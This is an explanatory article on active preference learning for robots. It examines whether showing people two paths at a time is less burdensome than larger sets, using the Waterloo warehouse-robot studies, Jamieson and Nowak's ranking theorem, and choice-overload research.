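# Asking people to compare two paths at a time when teaching a robot their preferences

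## How a robot learns from a choice between paths

Active preference learning teaches a robot how someone wants a task done. The robot shows a person two or more ways to do the task, and the person says which is best. Software uses the answers to estimate what the person cares about, then uses that estimate to pick the next question, which is the "active" part. Researchers have tried the method on delivery robots, robot arms, simulated cars and exoskeletons. Many of them show exactly two options at a time, usually because they consider choosing among many more demanding.

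People could instead state their preferences directly, by putting one number on how much speed matters and another on safety, but even specialists find this hard. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight such numbers, called weights, for a simulated moon lander so that it would land the way a particular expert liked. Participants who worked without guidance changed their weights about 50 times on average, and landers trained on the final weights touched down on the pad in 20% of attempts. Those who also saw a running score of how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices still made 44 changes, and their landers reached 63%. The groups were very small (five people and six) and worked from someone else's preferences, so the study provides little evidence about how well people know their own. It does suggest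 that people find it hard to predict behaviour from a set of weights.

Trial and error seems to be the normal way to design reward formulas. Eight teams that had published work on self-driving cars described their methods for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), and all eight had adjusted their formulas by hand until the car behaved acceptably. In *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning*, Wilde (2020) calls setting weights "an unintuitive and possibly challenging task" for non-experts.

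People could instead show the robot what to do, but how well that works depends heavily on the task and the controls. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people demonstrate three tasks to a robot arm by moving it by hand, using a joystick and making hand gestures, then replayed the recordings. Replays succeeded 88% to 99% of the time for picking up a peg, but only about half the time for wrapping a cable, whichever way people taught it. Most failures were handling errors, such as a lost grip or a badly aligned probe, and few came from misunderstanding the goal.

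Even a skilled demonstration may not show what a person wants from a robot. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) cites driving research in which people wanted a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they did, so a perfect copy of their driving would still have been wrong. People can choose between two finished motions without assigning numbers or having the dexterity to demonstrate one.

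### From one answer to a range of weights

Take a delivery robot with two ways to reach a door. Path A takes 80 seconds and crosses a pedestrian walkway once. Path B takes 100 seconds and stays off the walkway. A path (researchers often say "trajectory") is one complete way the robot could move from start to goal. Travel time and the number of crossings are features, meaning measurable properties of a path. Each feature has a weight for how much it matters to the person, and the cost function adds everything up:

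$$\text{cost} = w_{\text{time}} \times \text{seconds} + w_{\text{cross}} \times \text{crossings}$$

Lower is better. Many papers use a reward function, which is the same sum with the sign reversed.

Doubling both weights doubles every path's cost but doesn't change how the paths rank, so only the ratio of the weights matters. Shi and Knox (2026) note this for the general case in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. We can therefore set the time weight to 1, which makes the crossing weight $w$ the number of seconds the person would give up to avoid one crossing. Path A then has a cost of $80 + w$, and path B has a cost of 100.

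If the person picks B, then $100 < 80 + w$, so $w$ is above 20. If the robot next offers a 45-second detour around a single crossing and the person turns it down, then $w$ is also below 45. Bıyık calls the remaining weights, those between 20 and 45, the feasible set.

With more features, the same thing happens in more dimensions. The delivery robot in the *CRED* experiments (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trades path length against distance travelled on several kinds of ground, including grass and asphalt. Each preference gives an inequality on the whole list of weights, which cuts the space of possible weights along a plane and discards one side.

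### Two paths, several paths, or a full order

A query is a set of paths shown to a person with a question about them. In a pairwise comparison, the person picks the better of two paths. In a best-of-many choice, the person picks the best of three or more. In a ranking, the person puts three or more paths in order. People could also score each path separately, but *APReL* (2021), a paper on a software library for this kind of learning, states that rating paths takes more mental effort than comparing or ranking them.

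Two more paths to the same door bring out the difference.

| Path | Seconds | Crossings | Cost if $w = 18$ | Cost if $w = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 1 | 98 | 110 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 65 | 2 | 101 | 125 |
| D | 55 | 3 | 109 | 145 |

A person who considers one crossing as bad as 18 extra seconds of travel would choose A over B, and the robot can conclude that $w$ is below 20. Asked for the best of all four paths, the person would again choose A. The robot then also learns that the person prefers A to C, which is 15 seconds quicker but has one more crossing, so $w$ must lie between 15 and 20. A full ranking (A, B, C, D) would also show that the person prefers B to C, which narrows the range to between 17.5 and 20.

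Asking about more paths doesn't always teach the robot more. Someone with a weight of 30 picks B from the pair, picks B from the four, and ranks the four B, A, C, D. The robot learns only that $w$ is above 20 from each answer, even though ranking four paths takes the person more work.

Wilde writes an ordering as a set of pairwise relations, which makes it easy to see what the person has supplied. Comparing two paths gives one relation, naming the best of four gives three, and ranking all four gives six, though some of these may be redundant, as the example shows.

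### Allowing for unreliable answers

So far the person has never made a mistake. Real people misjudge, hesitate, or care about something that isn't among the features (perhaps path B passes a barking dog). If the robot treated every answer as certain, one slip could throw out the true weights for good. Most systems therefore use a choice model, a formula for the probability that a person with given weights picks each option. The common one is the logit model, also associated with the psychologist Duncan Luce. For $k$ paths with costs $C_1, \dots, C_k$, the probability of picking path $i$ is

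$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_i}}{e^{-\beta C_1} + e^{-\beta C_2} + \dots + e^{-\beta C_k}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the cheaper path. At zero the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the best path wins almost every time. With only two paths the formula reduces to

$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (C_A - C_B)}}$$

which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model.

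For the person with a weight of 30, path B's cost is 10 lower than path A's, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the probability of picking B from the pair is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 73%. With all four paths on the screen, the probabilities are 68% for B, 25% for A, about 6% for C and about 1% for D. When two paths have nearly equal costs, the formula makes the choice between them close to a coin flip. This fits the observation in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) that users struggle to choose consistently between near-equal paths.

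An answer now shifts the odds without ruling anything out. Suppose the robot starts by assigning equal probability to a weight of 10 and a weight of 30. A person with a weight of 10 would pick B over A 27% of the time, and a person with a weight of 30 would do so 73% of the time. After seeing B chosen, the robot assigns a 73% probability to the weight of 30. Later answers can still reverse that. Researchers commonly treat a ranking of four paths as a series of separate choices: the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two.

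The four-path calculation used the same $\beta$ as the two-path one, which assumes that people compare four paths as carefully as two. If showing four paths halved $\beta$, the probability of picking B would drop from 68% to 50%. Experiments are needed to find out whether people compare less carefully when shown more paths, and much of the case for using pairs depends on the answer.

### What teaching costs the person

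The burden of teaching a robot includes the effort of answering each query and the number of queries, and one can rise while the other falls. Together they largely determine the total time. A long enough session tires the person, which may make later queries harder.

Response time, the seconds between seeing a query and answering it, is the easiest to record, but it includes time spent watching as well as thinking. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), where people compared vibration patterns rather than robot motions, 40 comparisons took 763 seconds on average, or about 19 seconds each, including replays. Robot videos can take longer. If each motion takes 15 seconds to play, a pair takes 30 seconds to watch and a set of four takes a minute. Drawing paths as lines on a map, as in the study by Tung and colleagues, avoids most of this viewing time because a person can look at them together.

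Error rate, the share of queries in which the person picks the wrong path, is harder to measure because researchers have no correct answers to check a person's preferences against. Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer, for instance that the robot should avoid crossing asphalt roads, so that they could check the learned weights against a known target. This measures the accuracy of the whole teaching process, which depends on the robot's choice of queries as well as on the person's care. Following an instruction may also be easier or harder than consulting one's own taste.

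The standard measure of perceived effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The original version combines the six ratings in a weighted average, but many researchers skip the weighting. In *Just Like This* (2026), a study of hand gestures in graphics software, participants set six sliders from 0 to 100, and the score is the plain mean. Vanc and colleagues used five items on a scale of 1 to 7, and the vibration study used a scale of 0 to 20. Because of these differences, a score is mainly useful for comparison with other scores from the same study.

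The separate workload ratings can reveal more than the total. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared 12 people who answered pairwise comparisons with 12 others who had physically guided a robot arm. Physical demand was 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for the guiding. Overall workload was 17.4 for the comparisons and 24.2 for the guiding, a gap that could easily be chance with groups of that size. When the researchers left out physical demand, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. Comparisons were clearly less physically demanding, but the study found no clear reduction in mental effort, which is the kind of effort that matters when the alternative to two paths is four paths on the same screen.

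Tung and colleagues had participants rate, on a seven-point scale, how easy it was to choose between the paths shown. This rating reflects the effort of a single query more closely than a workload score does, but people still give it after a whole batch of queries and have to average over them.

Fatigue gets the least direct attention. The gesture study added a separate rating of arm and hand tiredness from 0 to 10, because the physical item in the NASA-TLX suits whole-body effort. Someone comparing paths is more likely to tire mentally, which should make their answers slower or less consistent late in a session. Designers often just try to prevent fatigue. Tung and colleagues limited their study to three methods for this reason, and Muslimani and colleagues showed participants only 15 of their 148 pairs of clips to avoid overwhelming them.

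Suppose people answer ten pairs in one session and ten sets of four in another, and report less workload for the pairs. That is good evidence that a pair is an easier query, but it doesn't show that teaching with pairs takes less work overall, because the robot may learn more from each set of four and need fewer of them. A fairer test runs each method until the robot has learned equally well, then compares the total time and workload. The number of comparisons can grow quickly. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots, covering every pair of settings took 153 comparisons.

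Hirota and colleagues point out that a pairwise comparison carries at most one bit of information, so the robot may have to ask for many of them. Although each pair is a smaller question than a larger set, using pairs may not reduce the person's total effort. Suppose, for illustration, that a pair takes 10 seconds to answer and a set of four takes 18, and that the robot needs 20 pairs, or 200 seconds of answers, to learn the person's preferences. If ten sets of four would teach it as much, they would be faster, at 180 seconds. If it needed 15 sets, they would take 270 seconds, and the pairs would be faster.

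## A warehouse robot that shows two routes at a time

Robots that carry materials around a factory share the floor with pedestrians and human-driven vehicles. The people in charge may want a robot to stay out of a storage area, slow down near the loading docks or keep to one-way lanes. Between 2018 and 2020, Nils Wilde, Dana Kulić, Stephen Smith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada developed a system that lets a non-specialist draw such rules on a map. The system then learns how strictly the robot should follow each rule by having the person choose between paths. In the group's first paper, people can rank any number of paths. In the third, the system shows only two at a time, which the researchers say reduces the burden on the user.

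The system first appeared in 2018 in *Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning through Interaction*, by Wilde, Kulić and Smith. Each rule has a weight in units of time, like the crossing weight in the delivery example. A path's score is its travel time plus the weights of the rules it breaks, and lower scores are better. On one of the paper's maps, a path that obeys every rule takes 62 seconds, and a path that cuts through a forbidden area takes 46. Someone who accepts the shortcut must consider crossing the area no worse than 16 extra seconds of travel.

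The system first treats every rule as strict and plans a path that obeys them all. It then offers alternatives that save time by breaking rules.

### Two answers that settle a path

Wilde and colleagues illustrate the method with a small map that has two zones to avoid and three paths that matter. The penalties for entering zones 1 and 2, $w_1$ and $w_2$, are unknown, and every segment of the map takes one unit of time.

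| Path | Time | Zones entered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 8 | none | $8$ |
| Short | 4 | 1 and 2 | $4 + w_1 + w_2$ |
| Middle | 6 | 1 | $6 + w_1$ |

At the start, each weight could be anything from 0 to 8. Higher values would make no difference, because a penalty of 8 already makes any path through a zone worse than the long path. On a graph with $w_1$ on one axis and $w_2$ on the other, the possible weights fill a square with an area of 64.

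The robot first shows the long path and the short path, and the person picks the short one. Its cost must therefore be no higher:

$$4 + w_1 + w_2 \le 8, \quad \text{so} \quad w_1 + w_2 \le 4$$

This leaves a triangle with an area of 8 in the corner of the square. The robot now has a limit on the two penalties combined, but no information about how the total is split between zone 1 and zone 2. Either zone could account for all of it.

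Next the robot shows the short path and the middle path, and the person picks the middle one:

$$6 + w_1 \le 4 + w_1 + w_2, \quad \text{so} \quad w_2 \ge 2$$

Both paths enter zone 1, so its penalty cancels out. A comparison only gives information about how two paths differ. The remaining weights form a smaller triangle with corners at $(0, 2)$, $(0, 4)$ and $(2, 2)$ and an area of 2.

The robot has only narrowed the first weight to between 0 and 2 and the second to between 2 and 4, but it can stop asking because the middle path is at least as good as the others everywhere in the triangle. At the corner $(0, 2)$, the long, short and middle paths cost 8, 6 and 6. At $(0, 4)$ they cost 8, 8 and 6, and at $(2, 2)$ they all cost 8. Costs change at a constant rate between corners, so no other path can cost less than the middle one inside the triangle.

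Different weights can lead to the same best path, and Wilde and colleagues call a set of such weights an equivalence region. The robot only needs to find the right region, which usually takes far fewer questions than finding the exact weights. In the worst case, the robot must ask about every possible path, and a large map can have an enormous number of them. But in simulations on the layouts of real industrial facilities, with 5 to 20 rules, the method needed only 4 to 12 rounds of questions. The simulated people in those tests never made a mistake.

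### How rankings became pairs

In each round of the 2018 method, the robot can show any number of new paths along with the best one so far, and the person ranks them all, with ties allowed. In their simulations, however, Wilde and colleagues always paired one new path with the current best. They gave no reason for this and didn't try larger sets. The simulations couldn't have shown which format was less work, because simulated people don't get tired.

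In *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019), the same three researchers, Wilde, Kulić and Smith, asked people to compare only two paths at a time. They reasoned that a set of pairwise comparisons can express any longer ranking, and that ranking more than two paths "might be unnecessarily challenging" for the person. For the second reason, they cite *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* by Jamieson and Nowak (2011), a mathematical paper on recovering a ranking from a small number of comparisons.

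By 2020 the only reason still given for using pairs was to reduce the burden on the person. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) wrote that they used pairs "as choosing between numerous alternatives is more demanding". They again cited Jamieson and Nowak.

The claim became firmer and broader between 2019 and 2020, changing from a tentative statement about ranking to a flat one about choosing. Choosing is usually easier, since a person can name the best of four paths without deciding which comes third, so evidence that ranking is hard wouldn't show that choosing is hard. The word "numerous" also leaves it unclear whether three or four paths are too many. None of the three Waterloo papers reports an experiment on either question. Wilde's doctoral thesis, also from 2020, includes both versions of the claim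 in different chapters, with the same citation.

Comparing pairs tells the robot as much as a full ranking would, provided the person never makes a mistake. Suppose the robot had shown all three paths from the example together and asked for a ranking. The person would have ranked the middle path first, the short path second and the long path last. Preferring middle to short means $w_2 \ge 2$, and preferring short to long means $w_1 + w_2 \le 4$. These are the same two inequalities that the robot learned from pairs. The ranking also puts middle above long, which means $w_1 \le 2$, but this already follows from the other two.

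The same is true of longer rankings. As Wilde and colleagues noted in 2018, a ranking of $k$ paths yields $k-1$ non-redundant constraints, because the relations between neighbours in the order imply all the others. A ranking of four paths, which contains six pairwise relations, therefore yields only three such constraints.

So a robot that uses pairs can learn anything a ranking would teach it, but it generally has to ask more questions. In the example, one ranking would have replaced two comparisons, and those two revealed the person's full order only because each was between neighbours in that order. Someone who considers each zone as bad as five units of time would choose the long path over the short one and then over the middle one. The robot would have found the best path, but it would need a third comparison to learn that this person prefers the middle path to the short one.

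The person may not need to rank anything. If the robot had shown all three paths and asked only for the best, the person would have picked the middle one, which means that $w_2 \ge 2$ and $w_1 \le 2$. The remaining weights would fill a rectangle with an area of 12, six times that of the triangle. But the middle path is the best throughout this rectangle too, so that one answer would have been enough to choose the path. The smaller triangle would help only if the robot also had to plan other trips through the same zones. The 2019 argument leaves out this option because it compares pairs only with rankings.

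The argument also becomes weaker when people make mistakes, which is the situation the 2019 paper set out to handle. In its model, the person answers each comparison correctly with some probability above one half. If this probability is 90% and the robot asks separately about each pair among three paths, the answers will form a circle 9% of the time, with the person preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A ranking can't contain a circle, because the person has to resolve any conflict before answering. If the robot treated a ranking as three independent answers, it would misjudge how much evidence it had. An experiment with people would be needed to show whether resolving the conflict makes the answer more reliable or is just extra work for the person.

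### Showing the preferred path again

When the person picks a path, the Waterloo system shows it again in the next comparison for the same trip, alongside one new path. This way, the robot can already drive the best path found so far, and the person can answer further questions whenever it is convenient. Wilde and colleagues describe this person as "on-the-loop".

Wilde's thesis adds that people may become frustrated if they keep seeing paths very different from the ones they preferred, as if their answers had made no difference. Repeating the preferred path lets the solution develop step by step and balances exploring new options with using what the robot has already learned.

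Repeating paths probably also makes the comparisons easier, because after the first question the person has only one unfamiliar path to study. Twenty comparisons about one trip involve at most 21 different paths, rather than the 40 needed if both were new every time. Results from the Waterloo system may therefore not apply to comparisons between two unfamiliar paths, and vice versa.

This advantage comes from repeating a path, and larger sets can have it too. The 2018 method already allowed the robot to show the current best path with several new ones. With three new paths at a time, the person would see 22 different paths in seven queries and look at 28 in total, counting repeats. Covering 21 paths in pairs takes 20 queries, and the person looks at 40 in total, because every pair includes the current best path. With the larger sets, however, the robot must choose three new paths before it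 gets an answer, so some of them may waste the person's time.

Repeating a path also limits what the robot can ask, since the most informative pair may not include the current best. Wilde and colleagues show that if the robot is free to choose both paths, picking the best question one step at a time achieves at least 63% of what an ideal plan would on their measure of learning. For the version that repeats a path, they proved only that the robot will eventually find the right path, provided the person answers correctly more often than not. They used this version anyway because it lets the robot keep working while it learns.

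### A study with 31 people

The 2020 paper also reports the group's first test of the learning system with people. Wilde and colleagues recruited 31 participants, 24 of whom were affiliated with Waterloo's engineering faculty. Ten had used the system once before. In sessions of about an hour, participants saw a map of a simulated facility, modelled on a real one, with labelled areas such as loading docks and an assembly line. They drew whatever traffic rules they considered appropriate, from 10 to 38 each, with an average of 21.

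Each participant then answered up to 20 pairwise comparisons. The screen showed both paths together on the map, along with each path's duration and the restrictions it broke, such as a speed limit or an area to avoid. Participants also rated how acceptable both paths were in every round and explained their choice in every third round.

The robot had to learn about many trips between different parts of the facility. Before each question, the system sampled five trips at random and picked the one where a new path was expected to save the most time. As a result, the first few comparisons were usually between very different paths and later ones between more similar paths, so participants may have faced the hardest questions when they were most tired. Switching between trips also reduced the benefit of repeating the preferred path, because both paths were new the first time a trip came up, and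 a preferred path might not reappear until several questions later.

All but one participant accepted at least one alternative to the path that followed their rules. On average, participants chose the alternative in 44% of comparisons. They rejected the original path at some point for 62% of the trips they saw.

Wilde and colleagues calculated how much longer the robot's trips took with the rules in place than they would have with no rules. The rules made trips 81% longer before the comparisons and 55% longer afterwards. Total travel time fell by 14%, and about a third of the delay caused by the rules disappeared. The delay also varied less between participants, with its standard deviation falling from 43 to 22 percentage points.

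These results are good evidence that people will relax their own rules once they see how much time the rules add. They are weaker evidence that the robot learned what each person wanted, because the researchers had no independent record of the participants' preferences. The system also began by treating every rule as strict, so the answers could only loosen the rules, which made shorter trips likely. Shorter trips were still not guaranteed, as Wilde and colleagues point out, because a person might accept a slower path that makes better use of a preferred road.

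Participants also filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The mean score was 69 and the median was 75; two outliers account for the difference. Wilde and colleagues cite an average of 75 for graphical interfaces in a large collection of earlier surveys. The score covers the whole system, including the tools for drawing rules, so it doesn't measure how people felt about the comparisons alone. Participants also rated, from 1 to 10, how well they had specified the robot's behaviour. They did this after drawing the rules, after the comparisons and after a final exercise in steering the robot by remote control, and the average stayed between 7.5 and 7.9.

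The researchers found contradictory answers from 4 of the 31 participants. For example, a person's choice on one trip might imply that avoiding a zone is worth at most 10 extra seconds, while a choice on another trip implies that it is worth at least 12, so no weight fits both answers. The person may have made a mistake or cared about something that the cost function leaves out. Other participants probably made mistakes that went unnoticed, because many wrong answers don't contradict anything. The system can't detect contradictions within a single trip, since it only asks questions that earlier answers have left open. The count of four is therefore a minimum, and it doesn't show that people answer pairwise comparisons reliably.

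The study shows that comparing two paths at a time is workable, since people could answer up to 20 comparisons within a one-hour session and the robot could use the answers to shorten its trips. No group saw more than two paths at a time, so the study doesn't test whether pairs are easier than sets of three or four. The questionnaires covered trust, confidence and usability but didn't measure mental effort, so it is also unknown how demanding the pairs were.

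Later researchers have looked at how to make pairs easier to compare, but they haven't tested pairs against larger sets. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) describes a way to choose two paths with clearly different costs, so that people can tell them apart. In 2026, Tung and colleagues asked 25 people how easy it was to choose, but every query was a pair.

Complaints from the Waterloo participants suggest that comparing pairs can also be a burden. Almost half wanted to change their rules while comparing paths, which the system didn't allow. Some were frustrated when they disliked something about both paths and had to pick the less bad one. Others said they had rejected an alternative because it broke both a major rule and a minor one, although they would have accepted a path that broke only the minor rule.

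Suppose the minor rule is worth 5 seconds to someone and the major rule is worth 40. The robot offers a path that breaks both rules and saves 20 seconds. The person turns it down, and the robot learns only that the two rules together are worth at least 20 seconds, not which rule made the person refuse. If the screen had also shown a path that broke only the minor rule and saved 12 seconds, the person could have chosen it straight away. With pairs, the robot may still offer that path later, but the person has to reject a bad offer first.

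One remedy would be to show a third path. Wilde and colleagues instead proposed learning more from each answer, for example by letting people explain a choice or mark the part of a path they dislike. According to the University of Waterloo's project page, the group has since extended the work to corrections, where people change the robot's path themselves.

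## The ranking theorem cited in support of pairs

To support using pairs, Wilde and colleagues cited a paper by Jamieson and Nowak, of the University of Wisconsin, on how few pairwise comparisons a computer needs to sort objects by someone's preferences. Jamieson and Nowak proved that the number can be very small if the computer has information about how the objects relate to one another and chooses each question based on the earlier answers. They didn't study how hard the questions are for people.

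### Counting the possible orders

Three objects have 6 possible orders, four have 24, and $n$ objects have $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$. A pairwise comparison has two possible answers, so in the worst case it removes at most half of the remaining orders. Finding the right order therefore takes about $\log_2(n!)$ comparisons, which grows like $n \log n$. For 100 objects, that is 525 comparisons. Standard sorting methods come close to this minimum, but few people would answer 525 questions about robot paths.

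The number falls when some orders are impossible. Jamieson and Nowak assume that each object has a known position in a space of $d$ dimensions, and that the person has an ideal point somewhere in that space and prefers objects closer to it. Suppose three paths pass 1, 2 and 4 metres from someone's desk, and only this distance matters to them. If their ideal distance is 2.2 metres, they rank the 2-metre path first, the 1-metre path second and the 4-metre path last. Nobody could rank the 2-metre path last, because it lies between the other two, so only four of the six orders are possible.

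With two dimensions, the objects are points on a plane. Asking which of two objects the person prefers is the same as asking which side of the line midway between them the ideal point is on. A hundred objects make 4,950 pairs, each with its own line, and these lines cut the plane into about 12 million regions. People whose ideal points fall in the same region rank all 100 objects identically, so only about 12 million orders are possible. Since 23 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 8.4 million possibilities and 24 can distinguish 16.8 million, the minimum drops from 525 questions to 24.

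For large $n$, the number of possible orders is roughly

$$\frac{n^{2d}}{2^d \, d!}$$

and the minimum number of questions grows like $2d \log_2 n$. Going from 100 objects to 200 raises the minimum from 24 to 28 in two dimensions. Without any structure, it would rise from 525 to about 1,245.

Jamieson and Nowak note that their model also covers rankings by a weighted sum of features, which is how most of these robots score paths. But the saving depends on having many more objects than dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, $d + 1$ or fewer objects can come in any order, so the structure doesn't help. The Waterloo participants drew 21 rules on average, and with that many features, as many as 22 paths could in principle come in any order.

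### Which questions the computer can skip

At least 24 questions are needed, but 24 may not be enough, because some answers may rule out very little. Jamieson and Nowak therefore designed a method for choosing the questions. The computer takes the objects in random order and adds them to the ranking one at a time. Before asking the person to compare two objects, it checks whether the earlier answers already determine the result. If they do, it fills in the answer itself. It asks only when the comparison is "ambiguous", meaning that some of the ideal points still possible are closer to one object and some are closer to the other.

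The four delivery paths from the first section show how this works with a single unknown weight. Each pair has a tipping point, the weight at which the two paths have the same cost. The tipping points are 20 seconds for A and B, 17.5 for B and C, 15 for A and C, 15 for B and D, 12.5 for A and D, and 10 for C and D. If the person prefers B to A, the weight is above 20 and therefore above all the other tipping points, so one answer reveals the whole order. If the person prefers A to B, the other five comparisons are still ambiguous. The computer might next ask about B and C. If the person prefers B, the weight is between 17.5 and 20, and no tipping point lies in between, so two answers have settled all six pairs.

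Ambiguous comparisons become rare as the ranking grows. Ranking 50 points on a plane determines which of about 731,000 regions contains the ideal point. Comparing a 51st point with one of the 50 adds a new line, which crosses at most 1,226 of those regions. If every region is equally likely to contain the ideal point, as Jamieson and Nowak assume, the line has about a 1 in 600 chance of crossing the one that does. Even with 50 such comparisons, the computer can usually place the new point without asking anything.

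In general, once the computer has ranked $k$ objects, the chance that comparing one of them with the next object is ambiguous shrinks like $1/k^2$. There are $k$ such comparisons, so the expected number of questions about the new object shrinks like $1/k$. Adding these up over all the objects gives a sum that grows like $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots$, which is logarithmic, so the average total is on the order of $d \log n$.

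That result doesn't give the exact number of questions, so Jamieson and Nowak also ran simulations with 100 random points in spaces of 1 to 100 dimensions. The method never needed more than twice the minimum. They didn't simulate two dimensions, but if the same held there, 100 objects would take at most about 48 questions. An unlucky arrangement can take more questions. If the points lie along a certain curve, some people's regions have 99 sides, and the computer has to ask about every side.

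Choosing pairs at random is far less efficient. To find the exact order in two dimensions, the computer must ask about every pair whose line forms an edge of the person's region, and there are at least two of these. Even 3,500 random pairs out of the 4,950 have at best an even chance of including all of them.

This comparison makes random questions look worse than they would be for a robot, which rarely needs an exact ranking. *Inductive Pairwise Ranking* (2017) shows that when the computer knows the items' features, a modest number of random pairs can be enough to order them approximately. In *As you like it* (2018), random pairs are also enough to locate someone's ideal point to within a chosen tolerance, although adapting the questions to earlier answers works substantially better. A robot that only has to find the best path needs even less information. Picking one favourite from 100 objects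 takes at least 7 yes-or-no answers, compared with 24 for the full order in two dimensions.

### What Jamieson and Nowak wrote about people

Jamieson and Nowak give two reasons for working with pairs, and the first is mathematical. Each answer picks one side of a single dividing line, which makes the possible orders easy to count. Questions that compare more than two items have a similar geometry, but pairs are the simplest to analyse.

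Jamieson and Nowak's second reason is that pairs are the most common kind of query in many applications, "especially those involving human subjects". Their example is an eye test, in which the doctor shows the patient one lens after another, each time asking, "better or worse?" There are millions of possible prescriptions, but the doctor finds a good one after a handful of questions. They suggest the doctor can do this because he or she understands, at least intuitively, how prescriptions relate to one another.

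The eye test illustrates the theorem well, because knowing how the options are related reduces the number of questions needed. But the test is weak evidence that people find it easier to compare two options than four. A patient sees through one lens at a time and would have to remember the others, which is a good reason to compare only two, whereas someone looking at four routes on a map can see them all at once.

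Jamieson and Nowak barely discuss burden, remarking only that pairwise comparisons are expensive and time-consuming to collect, which limits what psychologists and market researchers can study. They wanted to reduce the number of pairs. They didn't time anyone, ask anyone about mental effort or compare pairs with larger sets.

The theorem gives some support to one part of Wilde and colleagues' 2019 argument, namely that asking for a ranking may be unnecessary because a few well-chosen pairs can reveal the whole order. It has no bearing on whether people find ranking hard, or on the group's 2020 claim about choosing. A designer can cite Jamieson and Nowak to argue that a robot may need few pairs, but needs other evidence that larger choices are harder.

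A method that shows people a whole list can also need few questions. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (Alon, Moran and Moran, 2026) studies a system that shows a complete ranking and has the person point out any two items in the wrong order. When the ranking comes from a weighted sum of $d$ features, the method needs at most on the order of $d^2 \log n$ rounds if every correction is right, so the bound also grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, $n$. Both methods are efficient because the features are known.

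### When people give wrong answers

The 24-question minimum and the $d \log n$ average assume that the person never makes a mistake. Jamieson and Nowak also consider two kinds of error. In the first, repeating a question gives a fresh, independent answer, as when different members of a crowd vote. The computer can then ask each ambiguous question several times and take the majority answer. By their formula, if 10% of answers are wrong, 32 answers to each ambiguous question are enough to be 95% sure of ranking 100 objects perfectly. The formula is conservative, so fewer might be enough in practice.

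A person may give the same wrong answer every time, so repeating a question doesn't help. For this case, Jamieson and Nowak have the computer gather indirect evidence from other objects. If someone prefers X to Z and Z to Y, that counts as a vote for X over Y. The resulting ranking is generally approximate.

They tested this version on existing data in which people had judged how similar 100 sounds were to one another. For each sound, the computer tried to rank the others by their similarity to it. With the sounds placed on a two-dimensional map, it requested 14.5% of the pairs, or roughly 700 comparisons. Its rankings disagreed with the human judgments on 31% of pairs. Rankings read directly off the map disagreed on 23%, so much of the error came from the map. 700 comparisons is far more than 24, and more than a robot could reasonably ask of one person.

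Later researchers have measured more precisely how many extra comparisons errors require. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) shows that if 10% of answers are wrong, sorting a long list of objects with no known positions takes about 2.28 times as many comparisons as it would with perfect answers. This assumes that the computer can repeat questions and get independent answers. If it can ask about each pair only once, no method can reliably recover the exact order. *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2017) found that sorting the items several times and combining the results worked about as well as much more elaborate methods.

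*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don’t Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) proved that when answers are noisy and the items have no known features, assuming a choice model such as Bradley–Terry reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor. Assuming a choice model therefore doesn't make up for not knowing the features.

When the features are known, a choice model can help a great deal. In *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019) point out that Jamieson and Nowak's 2011 method selects questions as if every answer were correct, even when it repeats questions to filter out errors. Canal's group used a choice model both to select questions and to interpret answers. They simulated people with different tastes in food, using a map of 10,000 dishes, and asked each simulated person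 80 questions. Their methods estimated preferences more accurately than an adapted version of the 2011 method. Even random pairs did better than the 2011 method when the answers were interpreted with a choice model. *PARWiS* (2026) likewise describes the 2011 method as effective when answers contain no errors but weak under the Bradley–Terry model.

The 2011 method saves questions by asking only about ambiguous comparisons, which may also make the questions harder to answer. As the region of possible ideal points shrinks, the comparisons that remain ambiguous are those whose dividing lines pass close to the person's ideal point. These are near-ties, which people struggle to answer consistently.

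Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, try to avoid unreliable comparisons. They assume that people answer least reliably when two items are nearly identical or have little in common. Their choice model treats both kinds of pair as noisy, which steers the computer towards pairs a moderate distance apart.

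## The jam experiment and the dispute over too much choice

Evidence that larger choices are harder has to come from experiments on people. In the best-known one, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams at the entrance of an upscale Californian grocery store. Everyone who came to the table got a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) report in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* that 30% of the people who saw 6 jams bought one, but only 3% of those who saw 24 did. Iyengar and Lepper's 2000 paper revived interest in choice overload, the idea that extra options can make people less willing to choose or less happy with what they chose.

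According to *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, a 2024 review, 60% of passers-by stopped at the table with 24 jams and 40% at the table with 6. So out of every 100 passers-by, about 2 bought jam after seeing the large display and 12 after seeing the small one. The review also says that buyers were happier with jam from the small display, but the jam study didn't measure satisfaction.

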